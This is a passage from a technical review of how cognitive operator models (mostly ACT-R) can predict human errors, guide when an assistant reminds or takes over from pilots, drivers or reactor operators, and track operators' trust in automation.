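log odds of skipping the step = 0.12 − 5.7L + 0.63n

Here n is the number of times the person's gaze has come to rest since the previous step, and L is 1 if any of those glances landed on the final button and 0 otherwise. After three glances, the probability of an error is about 88% if none landed on the button and about 2% if any did.

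The 2011 study first tested the equation on recordings. Thirty students filled in orders for ships, while arithmetic problems interrupted them and the screen erased their previous entries. The researchers found that a 75% threshold gave the best balance between missed errors and false alarms. They then kept the equation and threshold unchanged for 36 other students who were filling in stock market orders:

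| | Ship orders | Stock orders |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 15 of 18 | 25 of 27 |
| Correct actions wrongly flagged | 11 of 208 | 37 of 365 |
| Share of flags that were right | 58% | 40% |

The stock orders were the harder test, because both the task and the people were new.

In the live experiment, 15 students worked on ship orders with the system and 15 without it. When the predicted chance of an error reached 75%, the system showed a large red arrow pointing to the final button. Students without the system skipped this step 17 times in 180 opportunities, and students with it skipped it three times. The arrow appeared about 25 times. If the students with the system would have made 17 errors without it, roughly ten of the arrows were unnecessary.

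This is much stronger evidence than the flight-deck study, because the system acted before the error and the error rate fell from 9.4% to 1.7%. The experiment had no group that always saw the arrow, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing. Ratwani and Trafton argue that people learn to ignore reminders that are always on the screen.

The researchers also warn that the equation probably won't predict other kinds of error. People who repeat or skip a step in the middle of a task have often lost their place, and predicting those errors may require different warning signs. No ACT-R model ran during the experiment. The theory helped the researchers decide what to measure, and a simple equation predicted the errors. This may be a practical way to use a cognitive architecture when a full simulation would be too slow or too hard to build.

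More recently, researchers have trained software to find the warning signs. In *Visualizing Eye-Tracking Dynamics for Predicting Human Error in Virtual Reality*, Ghahremani, Niknam and colleagues (2026) train a separate neural network on each person's eye movements. In *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025) study whether bodily signals can reveal pilots' errors as they happen, rather than in a later investigation.

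Such methods may find signs that a theorist would miss, but a warning that an error is likely doesn't identify the action that needs attention. The red arrow helped because the system could identify the next button. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) likewise point out in *Windows into the mind* that adaptive cockpit assistance needs information about the situation as well as the pilot's state. An operator model could add the next step to a learned warning.

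### When errors are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an operator takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are errors. A detector catches 9 of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 correct actions, which is about 50. Only 9 of its roughly 59 flags, or about 15%, are right. If the operator acts every ten seconds, the assistant raises a flag about every three minutes and catches an error about every 19 minutes.

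The experiments on skipped steps avoided this problem by making errors common. Ratwani and Trafton interrupted participants and removed reminders from the screen to get enough errors to study. Without interruptions, participants skipped the final step only about 1% of the time. At that rate, about 14% of a detector's flags would be correct if it had the accuracy measured on the ship orders, and about 8% if it had the accuracy measured on the stock orders.

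Those estimates may be too pessimistic, because people who haven't been interrupted probably look straight at the final button and trigger fewer false alarms. Across four experiments, the equation predicted nine of the 11 errors that didn't follow an interruption. That is encouraging evidence that it can catch errors, but it doesn't measure how often the equation raises false alarms during uninterrupted work.

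Catching all 10 errors would raise the share of flags that are right only from 15% to about 17%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half its flags to be right while it catches 9 errors, the detector could wrongly flag only 9 of the 990 correct actions, or 0.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in this example. Researchers who report only overall accuracy or the share of errors caught therefore leave out the share of flags that are right, which matters most to the person receiving them.

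A second source of evidence can reduce false alarms. Suppose the assistant also checks the operator's gaze before raising a flag, and this check confirms 80% of the real errors but only 10% of the false alarms. It would then flag about 7 errors and 5 correct actions, so about 59% of its flags would be right. However, it would miss nearly 3 of the 10 errors instead of 1. How many misses are acceptable depends on what the assistant does after a flag.

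This calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. They may not, because the same gap in the operator model can cause errors in both. If the model lacks a shortcut, an operator who uses it will press an unexpected button and also look in an unexpected place.

Such gaps are easier to repair than random noise because they produce the same false alarm repeatedly. If a single missing shortcut caused 30 of the 50 false alarms, adding a rule for it would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to about 31%. The modeller would first have to establish that the shortcut was safe. Otherwise, the new rule would make the assistant appear more accurate by stopping it from flagging a common error.

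## Deciding when the assistant should take over

When an assistant detects a possible mistake, it has to choose between staying quiet, reminding the operator and taking control. Taking control makes sense if the assistant is less likely to fail than the operator, by a wide enough margin to justify the disruption. An operator model can help by estimating the operator's chance of failing, but researchers have mostly tested this use on simulated people.

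### The takeover rule

The assistant should take over when the operator's expected loss exceeds the assistant's expected loss plus the cost of the handoff:

P × L > Q × L + C

P is the operator's probability of failure, Q is the assistant's, and L is the loss if the task fails. C is the loss from the handoff itself, such as the time the operator needs to work out what the assistant is doing. Suppose L is 100, Q is 2% and C is 5. The average loss is 2 + 5 = 7 if the assistant takes over and 100P if it doesn't, so the assistant should take over if P is above 7%.

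Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold, Q + C/L. With a loss of 1,000 the threshold falls to 2.5%, and with a loss of 10 it rises to 52%. The assistant should therefore take over from a pilot with a 10% chance of failing if failure could destroy the aircraft, but not if it could only cause a short delay.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies the same kind of reasoning to fault detection. Its criterion depends on the person's and the machine's rates of misses and false alarms, the gains and losses from their decisions, and the probability of a fault. Suppose a missed fault causes a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm causes a loss of 10. A person misses 10% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of normal checks, while a machine misses 1% and raises false alarms on 5%. If one check in 1,000 has a fault, the average loss per check is 0.20 for the person and 0.51 for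 the machine, so the person is the better choice. If one check in 100 has a fault, the losses are 1.10 and 0.60, so the machine is better.

A takeover can be limited to a single control. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded immediately to a ground warning but forgot to retract the speed brake they had used to descend. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that retracting the brake automatically when the pilots applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash. Pilots would hardly ever want the speed brake and maximum thrust at once, so Q is tiny. C is also small, because the pilots keep flying. The system wouldn't need an operator model, since the two control settings conflict.

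### When the estimate is wrong

An error in P changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the model estimates 10% when the true figure is 4%, the assistant takes over at an average loss of 7, when leaving the operator alone would have meant an average loss of 4. If the model estimates 5% when the true figure is 15%, the assistant leaves the operator alone, and the average loss is 15 instead of 7. An estimate of 20% when the true figure is 60% does no harm, because the assistant should take over either way.

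The earlier clearance example shows how easily an operator model could lead to the first two kinds of error. The simulated pilot had a 12% chance of failing to recall the altitude with ACT-R's retrieval threshold at −1. If every such failure led to the full loss, the assistant would take over. At a threshold of −1.5, the chance of failure is 2% and the assistant would stay out. The decision changes at about −1.16, so a modest adjustment to a parameter that modellers usually have to estimate determines whether the pilot or the assistant enters the altitude.

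The estimate of Q can be wrong as well. A situation that confuses the operator may also be unlike anything the assistant's designers tested. If Q is really 15% in such situations, the takeover threshold should be 20%. An assistant that used its average failure rate of 2% would take over too readily.

Waiting can be worthwhile when the model's estimate is uncertain. Suppose P is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, depending on whether the pilot heard the message. The average is 8%, so an assistant that has to decide now should take over, for a loss of 7. If watching the pilot's eyes for a few more seconds would show whether the pilot heard the message, the assistant could take over only when P is 14%. The average loss would then be (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5, so waiting is better if the delay adds a loss of less than 2.5.

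### Reminding the operator first

A reminder is often better than a takeover because it costs less and leaves the operator in control. Suppose it costs 1 in distraction and prevents 70% of failures. The average losses are then:

| Operator's chance of failure | Do nothing | Remind | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 7 |

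The reminder is the best single action when the chance of failure is between about 1.4% and 20%, so having it available raises the takeover threshold from 7% to 20%. If there is time, the assistant can remind the operator first and take over only if that fails. At a 30% chance of failure, the average loss from this sequence is about 1.6, if the assistant can tell whether the reminder worked and the delay does no damage.

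The 70% would probably be lower for an overloaded pilot than for one who missed the alarm. An operator model that could distinguish these two cases would therefore improve the choice of help, even if its estimate of P were rough.

The harm a reminder can do also depends on its timing. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during takeoff. Once the aircraft has passed the speed at which the crew must decide whether to stop, the fire bell may not sound until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed. The designers judged that the crew could do more harm by reacting early than by learning of the fire late.

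Several options lie between a reminder and a takeover. An aircraft's collision avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend and expects them to begin within five seconds, but leaves the manoeuvre to them because its advice is occasionally wrong. Another system might act only with the operator's approval, or act after a few seconds unless the operator objects. These two differ most when the operator doesn't respond, because a system that needs approval does nothing while one that allows a veto goes ahead.

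*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the approval method in a fighter simulator. An AI recommended taking over altitude and heading, and the pilot could accept or refuse. Average mission performance was 89% with the AI, 81% with a conventional autopilot and 64% with no help. However, participants flew the three conditions in the same order both times, with the AI last, so practice may explain part of the gain. The paper also doesn't report how many people took part.

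### The pilot's associate

Inagaki traces the idea of moving tasks between a pilot and a computer during a flight to a 1974 University of Illinois project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, funded by the US Air Force. The researchers found that the pilot and the computer could each choose a reasonable course of action and still interfere with each other. They also noticed that either could do many of the tasks acceptably, so those tasks did not have to be permanently assigned to one of them.

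Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, proposed a rule for when the computer should take over. They treated tasks as customers in a queue and the computer as a backup server that starts work when the person's workload becomes excessive and stops when it becomes acceptable again.

Later projects gave the computer more knowledge of the job. The US military's Pilot's Associate programme combined several knowledge-based systems, including one that assessed the state of the aircraft and the world outside. A helicopter version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, used explicit models of the crew's tasks to coordinate sensors, communications and targeting equipment, according to *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface*.

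In *Dynamic Task Allocation*, Sherry and Ritter (2002) proposed representing the pilot's tasks and the mission in a cognitive architecture. A separate component would match the pilot's behaviour to those tasks, predict the phase of flight, and move tasks between the pilot and the automation. The design is close to a complete assistant with an operator model, but they offered it as guidance for designers and based their suggestions on earlier research on multitasking and interruptions.

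A more recent system, described in *Intelligent Systems Applied to Workload Monitoring and Task Allocation* (Grigsby, Crossman and colleagues, 2017), extends the idea to teams. It estimates the load on each user's vision, touch and thinking in real time, then uses the estimates to choose when to hand off a task and to whom.

### Thresholds on workload and performance

Some systems still use Chu and Rouse's approach, switching automation on when a measurement crosses a limit. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) describes one for people who supervise robots. It uses neural networks rather than a simulated mind. Some of the networks estimate several kinds of workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and information about the current task. Another uses the last three sets of estimates to predict the person's performance one minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to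 1.

SAHRTA then follows two rules:

- If predicted performance is below 0.70, or the last three workload estimates are all too high, automate every task the person isn't working on.
- If predicted performance is above 0.85, or the last three workload estimates are all too low, hand the tasks back.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.85 keeps control from switching back and forth. With a single limit of 0.70, predictions of 0.69, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 would turn the automation on, off, on and off. With the gap, it would stay on throughout unless the workload rule turned it off. Switching too slowly can also be a problem. Heard and colleagues point out that a system that reconsidered only every five minutes could leave someone overloaded for that long.

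In a pilot study, 18 people kept a moving marker centred, reset lights and gauges, managed fuel tanks and answered radio calls. Each job had its own screen, and people had to walk between the screens. Ten people worked without SAHRTA. The other eight used the full system for half the session and one of two partial versions for the other half. One version only automated tasks, while the other only changed how people and the system communicated, for example by letting people change a radio frequency by voice instead of with a mouse.

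The results for the busiest periods were:

| Measure | No SAHRTA | Automation only | Communication only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Time with fuel in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
| Time to answer a radio call | 9.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

Changing the communication helped about as much as automating tasks, which suggests an assistant can sometimes relieve an operator without taking anything over. But speaking worked unrealistically well, because the software treated anything a person said as the correct frequency. The overall scores for automation are also hard to compare with the others, since they average only the active tasks. Only four people tried each partial version, so the full system's poor result with the fuel tanks may be due to chance.

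People rated the busiest periods as less demanding with SAHRTA (15.2) than without it (18.7), on a scale from 6 to 30. Their NASA-TLX ratings at the end were almost identical, at 60.2 with SAHRTA and 60.0 without it.

A simpler manager finds a good division of work by trial and error. *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* (Frame, Boydstun and Lopez, 2019) simulates a person and a machine sharing four tasks. If their average accuracy is too low, the manager gives the task with the lowest accuracy to the other party. If accuracy is acceptable, it checks the person's heart rate and moves a task if the person seems overworked or bored. It can also return to the previous arrangement if that worked much better.

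Over 10,000 simulated runs, average accuracy was 66.3% with the manager, compared with 50.0% when the person did everything. Always choosing the better party for each task would have given 66.8%. These figures seem to follow largely from giving both parties random abilities, since the better of two random scores between 0 and 100% averages 66.7%. A trained analyst would start well above 50%, so the manager would have less room to improve accuracy. The simulation also measured only accuracy, so the manager could experiment with handoffs without penalty.

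### Simulating the alternatives

A threshold can signal that the operator is in trouble, but not which task the assistant should take over. An assistant with an operator model could start from its current estimate of the operator's state, simulate each possible division of work, and choose the division with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose an operator is handling the radio and the fuel, and fails in 120 of 1,000 simulated runs. The number falls to 110 if the assistant takes the radio and to 30 if it takes the fuel. With the same loss, assistant failure rate and handoff cost as before, the choices come out like this:

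| Choice | Operator's expected loss | Assistant's expected loss | Handoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take nothing | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Take the radio | 11 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Take the fuel | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Without help, the operator's 12% chance of failure is above the 7% threshold, but taking the radio would make matters worse.

Stevens and colleagues built an ACT-R model of intelligence analysts that estimated their workload over time, and they want to use it to answer "what-if" questions. The model might predict when an analyst will tire on a given combination of tasks, so that software could reassign a task before performance drops. They suggest using model tracing and tables of simulations prepared in advance to keep the model matched to the analyst, but they have not tested this during live work.

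Fisher, Frame and Stevens (2021), in *Using cognitive agents to design dynamic task allocation systems*, examined what happens when the model behind such decisions is wrong. Two simulated workers of the same type shared the four parts of the analysts' task, and a manager could reassign the parts after every 10 trials. The researchers used five types of worker:

- Constant workers had a fixed accuracy on each part.
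- Changeable workers had a 20% chance of a new accuracy on each part after every 30 trials.
- Capacity-limited workers became less accurate as they took on more parts.
- Inverted-U workers did best with a moderate number of parts.
- Fatigue workers became less accurate with sustained work and recovered when they had less to do.

There were also five managers. One relied on each worker's latest results and another on the average of all past results. Two fitted a model to the workers, one a capacity-limited model and the other an inverted-U model, and chose the division of work with the best predicted accuracy. The last assigned work at random. Fisher and colleagues ran each of the 25 combinations of worker and manager 500 times, simulating an hour of work each time.

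Managers did best when their model matched the workers, although the advantage was sometimes small. The capacity-limited and inverted-U managers did poorly with constant and changeable workers, whose accuracy doesn't depend on workload. The manager that used long-run averages was rarely the best, but it did moderately well across different types of worker.

To see how a wrong model misleads a manager, suppose w is the number of parts a worker has, and use these two equations:

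capacity-limited accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.8 − 0.65w)))

inverted-U accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 0.8(w − 2.5)²)))

The form of the equations comes from the study and the numbers are invented. They predict:

| Parts assigned | Capacity-limited | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% |
| 3 | 70% | 86% |
| 4 | 55% | 55% |

The limited-capacity and inverted-U models both predict 55% accuracy for a person handling all four parts, so a manager watching that person struggle can't tell which model is right. If the manager assumes limited capacity and leaves the person with one part, it expects 90% accuracy, but a person who follows the inverted U would still reach only 55%, now because of boredom. What-if simulation has to predict behaviour under arrangements the operator hasn't tried, where the available data do least to correct a wrong model.

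With fatigue workers, all the managers performed about as well as random assignment. None of the managers used a model of fatigue, because Fisher and colleagues couldn't estimate its parameters reliably with the software they had. This is discouraging, since fatigue is one of the main reasons an operator might need relief.

The workers were simple equations, not full ACT-R models, so the study doesn't show how well an ACT-R manager would do. ACT-R has many more assumptions that could be wrong, but decades of experiments support some of them. A follow-up, *Using cognitive models to design dynamic task allocation systems* (Fisher, Frame and Stevens, 2023), used ACT-R to simulate the workers and a simpler model to make the decisions. The most robust manager from the first round of simulations could improve the workers' performance, and so could corrective feedback.

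### Designing a controller in advance

Running thousands of simulations during an emergency may be too slow, and even thousands of successful runs can't prove that a takeover policy is safe. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle instead reduce an ACT-R model of a driver to a small model at the design stage. They then use software to find a controller that stays safe for every behavior the small model allows.

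The ACT-R driver follows another car along a single lane and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake based on time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's speed. A learning program gives the driver sequences of headways, sorted into four levels, and records which rules the driver fires and the acceleration it chooses. When two histories lead to the same later behaviour, the program treats them as one state. It then compares its reduced model with the ACT-R driver on random sequences and corrects any differences it finds.

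The same reading can produce different actions depending on the readings before it. A level-1 headway leads to an acceleration of 0 if the only earlier reading was also level 1. After the readings 1, 2, 1 it leads to an acceleration of 2, and after 1, 1, 2, 1 it leads to −2. The finished model has 13 states and, with four possible readings in each state, 52 transitions.

The researchers then set up a game between the controller and everything it can't control, including the driver, the car in front and errors in the sensors. A program called UPPAAL searches for a winning strategy, meaning one that satisfies the safety condition against every move the model allows. The resulting controller has three modes:

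- In nominal mode, it accepts the driver's choice of acceleration.
- In advisory mode, it gives a hint that prompts the driver to check the headway again.
- In intervention mode, it overrides the driver and brakes.

The controller chooses a mode by predicting the headway and the time to collision one or two steps ahead. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, 24 metres behind another car that is 4 metres per second slower. The headway is 24/20 = 1.2 seconds and the time to collision is 24/4 = 6 seconds. With the paper's example limits of 1.5 seconds for headway and 2 seconds for time to collision, the short headway alone would count as a risk.

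### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the car will not pass the one in front before reaching its destination. On a single lane, passing would mean a collision. The guarantee doesn't require a comfortable gap, and a car that stopped forever would satisfy it.

The guarantee also holds only if the driver behaves like the 13-state model. That model gives exactly one response to each history, so it can't represent a driver who usually brakes but occasionally forgets to. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest learning a probabilistic model in future. They also added the timing by hand. The learning program checked its model against random sequences, so it may have missed rare behaviour by the ACT-R driver. The ACT-R driver could also differ from a real one.

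The researchers also designed a loop to catch some of these errors by running the controller with the full ACT-R driver, looking for violations of the safety condition, and using them to improve the small model. They did not run the loop in the study, and no person drove with the controller.

In nominal mode, the car should apply the acceleration the driver chooses. But in two nominal-mode rows of the published simulation record, the driver chooses accelerations of −2 and 0, and the car applies 1 both times. The columns may come from slightly different moments.

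The method could still help designers compare assistants before building them. If UPPAAL finds no winning strategy for an assistant that can only give hints, the designers can add braking and search again. This would show how much authority the assistant needs to protect the modelled driver, though it might need more to protect a real one.

### NuHF-Claw's safety gate

NuHF-Claw, an April 2026 design for nuclear control rooms by Xiao and colleagues, brings an ACT-R model closer to use in live decisions. A language model writes ACT-R code for each procedure, and a "cognitive twin" of the operator runs it. NuHF-Claw converts the twin's time estimate into a probability of error and uses that probability to limit what the assistant can do.

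The conversion assumes that the time required follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. ACT-R supplies the median, and guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supplies the spread, 0.28. In this kind of analysis, the operator fails if the work takes longer than the time available:

probability of running out of time = 1 − Φ(ln(time available / median time) / 0.28)

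Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the operator has 15 minutes:

| Median time from ACT-R | Probability of running out of time |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 3.4% |
| 10 minutes | 7.4% |
| 11 minutes | 13.4% |

An error of one minute in the simulation can therefore double or halve the estimated risk. With the 7% takeover threshold from the earlier example, it would also change the decision.

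A second estimate covers mistakes not caused by running out of time. A language model takes less than 150 seconds to estimate the chance of a cognitive error from conditions such as the complexity of the situation. That may be fast enough for a reactor shutdown procedure that takes half an hour, but it would have been too slow in the Air France cockpit, where the aircraft left its safe limits in less than a minute.

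The "safety gate" then combines both estimates with the operator's predicted workload and confusion. If the overall risk is low, the assistant may help the operator navigate the screens. If the risk is high, the assistant can only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator must approve each action before it happens.

This is almost the reverse of the takeover rule, under which the assistant does more as the operator becomes more likely to fail. Xiao and colleagues want to keep a language model from acting on invented information and to leave the final decision to a person. Their approach makes sense if the situations that overwhelm operators also mislead the assistant. But it gives an overloaded operator another decision, and someone short of time may approve a bad suggestion without checking it. The gate would need separate estimates of the operator's and the assistant's risk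 of failure to determine when a takeover would be safer.

The evaluation used a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. Xiao and colleagues say that three graduate students took part, but later refer to six participants. The sessions lasted 20 to 40 minutes each and about three hours in total, which fits six people better than three. They report that the predicted times closely matched the students' cursor records, but give no figure for the errors. They also say that NASA-TLX ratings supported the workload estimates, but don't print the ratings.

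These checks test the twin's predictions. The paper doesn't compare operators working with and without the safety gate, or report how often the gate stopped a harmful suggestion. A direct test would mix bad suggestions with good ones, then count how many bad ones passed the gate and how many of those a busy operator approved.

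## How operators respond to the assistant

Operators work differently once an assistant starts helping them. They look less often at whatever it monitors, change their strategies and form an opinion of it. Whether a busy operator approves a bad suggestion, for example, depends partly on how the assistant's earlier suggestions turned out. A model that researchers fitted to unaided work can therefore become inaccurate once operators start using the assistant it was built for.

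Suppose a pilot working alone misses 5% of fuel leaks, and an assistant that warns about leaks misses 10%. If the pilot kept checking the gauges as before and acted on every warning, together they would miss only 0.5% of leaks, assuming independent errors. But a pilot who expects warnings may check less often, and miss 40% of the leaks that the assistant misses. Together they would then miss 4% of leaks, which is eight times what a model of the unaided pilot would predict and only slightly less than the 5% the pilot misses alone.

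The old model would also wrongly classify the pilot's less frequent glances at the gauge as an anomaly, which would raise the estimated chance of failure. Under the takeover rule, the assistant might then take over fuel management, giving the pilot even less reason to look at the gauge.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an operator's judgement of how far they can depend on the assistant when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as following a warning or leaving a task to the assistant. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes trust calibration as adjusting trust to match the assistant's actual reliability. Operators who trust an assistant too much may use it for jobs it can't do, while those who trust it too little may ignore good advice.

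Even an operator with calibrated trust in the assistant has to compare it with the alternative before deciding whether to rely on it. An operator who correctly believes that the assistant is right 70% of the time should use it if the other option is worse, but not if a nearby colleague is always right and just as fast.

### Learning from past outcomes

Instance-based learning is a theory of how people form such expectations. Each experience leaves a memory, called an instance, that records the situation, the choice and the outcome. When a similar situation arises, the person blends the remembered outcomes into an expectation for each option and picks the option with the best expected outcome. This experience then becomes another instance.

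In ACT-R, an instance's influence depends on M, its activation minus the penalties for mismatches with the present situation. The instance's share of the total weight is proportional to exp(M/s), where s is the noise setting. For a numerical outcome, the expectation is the average of the instances' outcomes, weighted by these shares.

Suppose an operator has used an assistant three times, in situations that all match the present one. With the decay of 0.5 and noise of 0.25 from the clearance example, each weight is proportional to one over the square of the memory's age:

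| Experience | Age | Weight now | Weight a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant was right | 60 s | 2% | 17% |
| Assistant was right | 30 s | 10% | 31% |
| Assistant was wrong | 10 s | 88% | 51% |
| **Expected reliability** | | **12%** | **49%** |

The simulated operator loses almost all confidence in the assistant after the failure, then regains some without new evidence because the memory of the failure fades. The operator's confidence also depends on the situation. If the assistant failed while using old data and its data are now fresh, a mismatch penalty of 0.5 would raise the expected reliability immediately after the failure from 12% to 51%.

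### Choosing a search aid

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, used an ACT-R model of this kind to simulate people searching drone images for a red circle. Before each search, the person chose one of two aids, each of which used an arrow to indicate where the target was. The automated aid responded at once but was right only 70% of the time, while a human "Commander" took five seconds but was always right.

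The screen also showed how old the automated aid's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. The aid failed if its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor, so a person who saw both facts could always tell whether it would work.

The model started with three memories: a successful automated search that took 3 seconds, a failed one that took 15, and a search with the Commander that took 8. If those times were typical and automation succeeded 70% of the time, always choosing it would take an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.6 seconds, less than the 8 seconds with the Commander. Automation would be faster on average as long as its reliability was above 58%. Someone who chose the right aid every time would average 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5 seconds.

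The model learned to use the information. When it saw only one fact, the automated aid would have failed in 48% of the cases where the model asked for the Commander. When it saw both facts, this share rose to 81%, so the model was much better at avoiding the aid when it was about to fail.

The model could also report a general estimate of the aid's reliability, which the researchers compared with ratings from 16 people:

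| Information shown | People's estimate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% |

The closeness of these figures is weak evidence for the theory. The human averages hardly vary, so answering 78% every time would have been off by about three points on average, about as much as the model was. Lebiere and colleagues left every ACT-R parameter at its default value, which limited how closely they could fit the model to the data, but they had developed the model using the same human data.

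Both the people and the model overestimated how good the aid was. At least for the model, this was probably because it tended to choose automation when the signs were good, and the aid worked 77% to 82% of the time on those occasions. An operator who uses an assistant only for easy cases could similarly become overconfident about its performance on hard ones.

A better test would track people's opinions as they change. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people estimated the automation's reliability after every decision it made. Predicting each rise and fall in those estimates would be stronger evidence for a model than matching four averages.

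### What only simulated operators have faced

Lebiere and colleagues then used the model to explore what would happen if an attacker interfered with the aids. They did not test any of these changes on people. The table shows how often the simulated person chose the Commander:

| Simulated change | Only age shown | Both facts shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| Extra automation failures throughout | 40% | 27% |
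| The same number of extra failures, all in the first third | 49% | 34% |
| Extra automation successes in the first third | 16% | 13% |
| Commander errors in the first third | 10% | 10% |

Early failures reduced reliance on automation the most. Concentrating the failures in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out, so timing mattered more than clustering. When a failure comes early, the person has few good experiences to weigh against it, and the failure also makes them less likely to try the aid again.

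Extra early successes led to the opposite problem, with the simulated person later using automation in situations where it usually failed. If real operators behave the same way, they would do better to see a fair sample of an assistant's performance from the start than unusually easy cases chosen to win them over.

The published estimates of trust are less clear. According to the text, early automation failures significantly reduced the model's estimate of reliability, but the printed estimates are higher after early failures (81% to 83%) than without them (77% to 81%). The changes in behaviour are therefore a safer basis for new experiments than the changes in estimated reliability.

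The order of training also mattered in the simulations. A simulated person who had practised with both facts did better when one disappeared than someone who had never seen both. When a second fact was added instead, performance suffered temporarily because memories from the less informative display still influenced the choice. An assistant that changed its explanations from day to day could therefore confuse its operator even if each explanation was accurate.

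### Switching between manual and automatic control

A driver drifting out of a lane has less time to consult memories than someone choosing a search aid. Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, argue that instance-based learning is too slow for such decisions. They instead used ACT-R's rule utilities, which change with rewards and don't require a memory search.

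In one experiment, 63 people steered a red circle along a winding line that scrolled down the screen. They could use the arrow keys or press the space bar to let the automation steer. Both modes sometimes failed to transmit a command. The experiment combined five levels of manual capability with five levels of automatic capability, from 30% to 70%, and each person spent 40 seconds on each combination. People used automation more when it worked well and manual control worked badly. They switched between modes most often when both were poor.

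Standard ACT-R had two problems with this task. Manual steering takes longer per cycle because the hands have to move, so the manual rules receive fewer rewards in the same time. The program also decides whether to leave the current mode without directly comparing it with the other one. Morita and colleagues changed the rewards to reflect how far the vehicle had travelled since the last reward. They also added a "gate" that compares two stored values:

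- Self-confidence is the utility of the rule for staying in manual mode.
- Trust is the utility of the rule for staying in automatic mode.

The simulated driver can switch to automation only if trust is at least as high as self-confidence, and can switch back only if self-confidence is at least as high as trust. The table shows each version's R² against the human data:

| Version | Time on the line | Use of automation | Number of switches |
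|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT-R | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| New rewards | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Gate | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| New rewards and gate | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The combined version was clearly the best, although the researchers compared all four on the same data. It still switched more often than people did, with a typical error of six switches in a 40-second run. An assistant using it would often predict that the operator would take back control when the operator did not intend to.

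In this model, trust changes only while the automation is in use. A driver who stops using it after it performs badly can't discover that it has improved, and will return only when their confidence in manual control falls. An assistant improved by a software update might therefore need to show its operator the improvement, perhaps by displaying what it would have done had it been in use.

The objection to instance-based learning seems too strong as a general rule. The line would scroll by about five pixels during a memory search of 0.2 seconds. That is a problem if the driver searches memory during every steering correction, but it would matter much less if the driver did so only when considering a switch.

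### Taking back the wheel

When a self-driving car reaches the limits of its ability, it asks the driver for help at a time the driver does not choose. *Towards a Cognitive Model of the Takeover in Highly Automated Driving* (Scharfe and Russwinkel, 2019) models the driver's response in ACT-R. The simulated driver notices the request, recalls what it means, stops any other activity and moves the hands to the wheel. It then checks the road ahead and the neighbouring lanes before deciding whether to follow the car in front or change lanes.

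The human data came from drives on real roads near Stuttgart, where a co-driver steered the car with hidden controls to make it seem automated. The researchers built the model from videos of 14 drivers and tested it on 14 others. Before the request, drivers either had no other task, listened to an audiobook, played Tetris, read a newspaper or searched for something in the back.

| Step after the request | Drivers' median time | Model's time |
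|---|---|---|
| Look at the request | 0.96 s | 0.37 s |
| Stop the other activity | 1.08 s | 0.62 s |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.32 s | 0.62 s |
| Look at the road | 2.28 s | 1.02 s |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, which Scharfe and Russwinkel take as evidence that the model is valid. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four steps in order, and numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 0.91. The model was about twice as fast as the drivers. Scharfe and Russwinkel suggest that drivers looked at other things before noticing the request, which would delay every step by the same amount. That can't be the full explanation, because the gap grows from 0.59 seconds at the first step to 1.26 at the last. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 38 metres in 1.26 seconds.

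The model did worst when drivers had been reading or searching, because ACT-R has no commands for folding a newspaper or turning the body. In a follow-up, *A Cognitive Model for Understanding the Takeover in Highly Automated Driving*, Scharfe and Russwinkel (2019) found that harder activities delayed all four steps. Experts' ratings of difficulty explained 11% of the variation in the time to look at the request and 29% in the time to put hands on the wheel. The model predicted that drivers would take between 1.37 and 4.86 seconds to carry out a decision, depending on the traffic.

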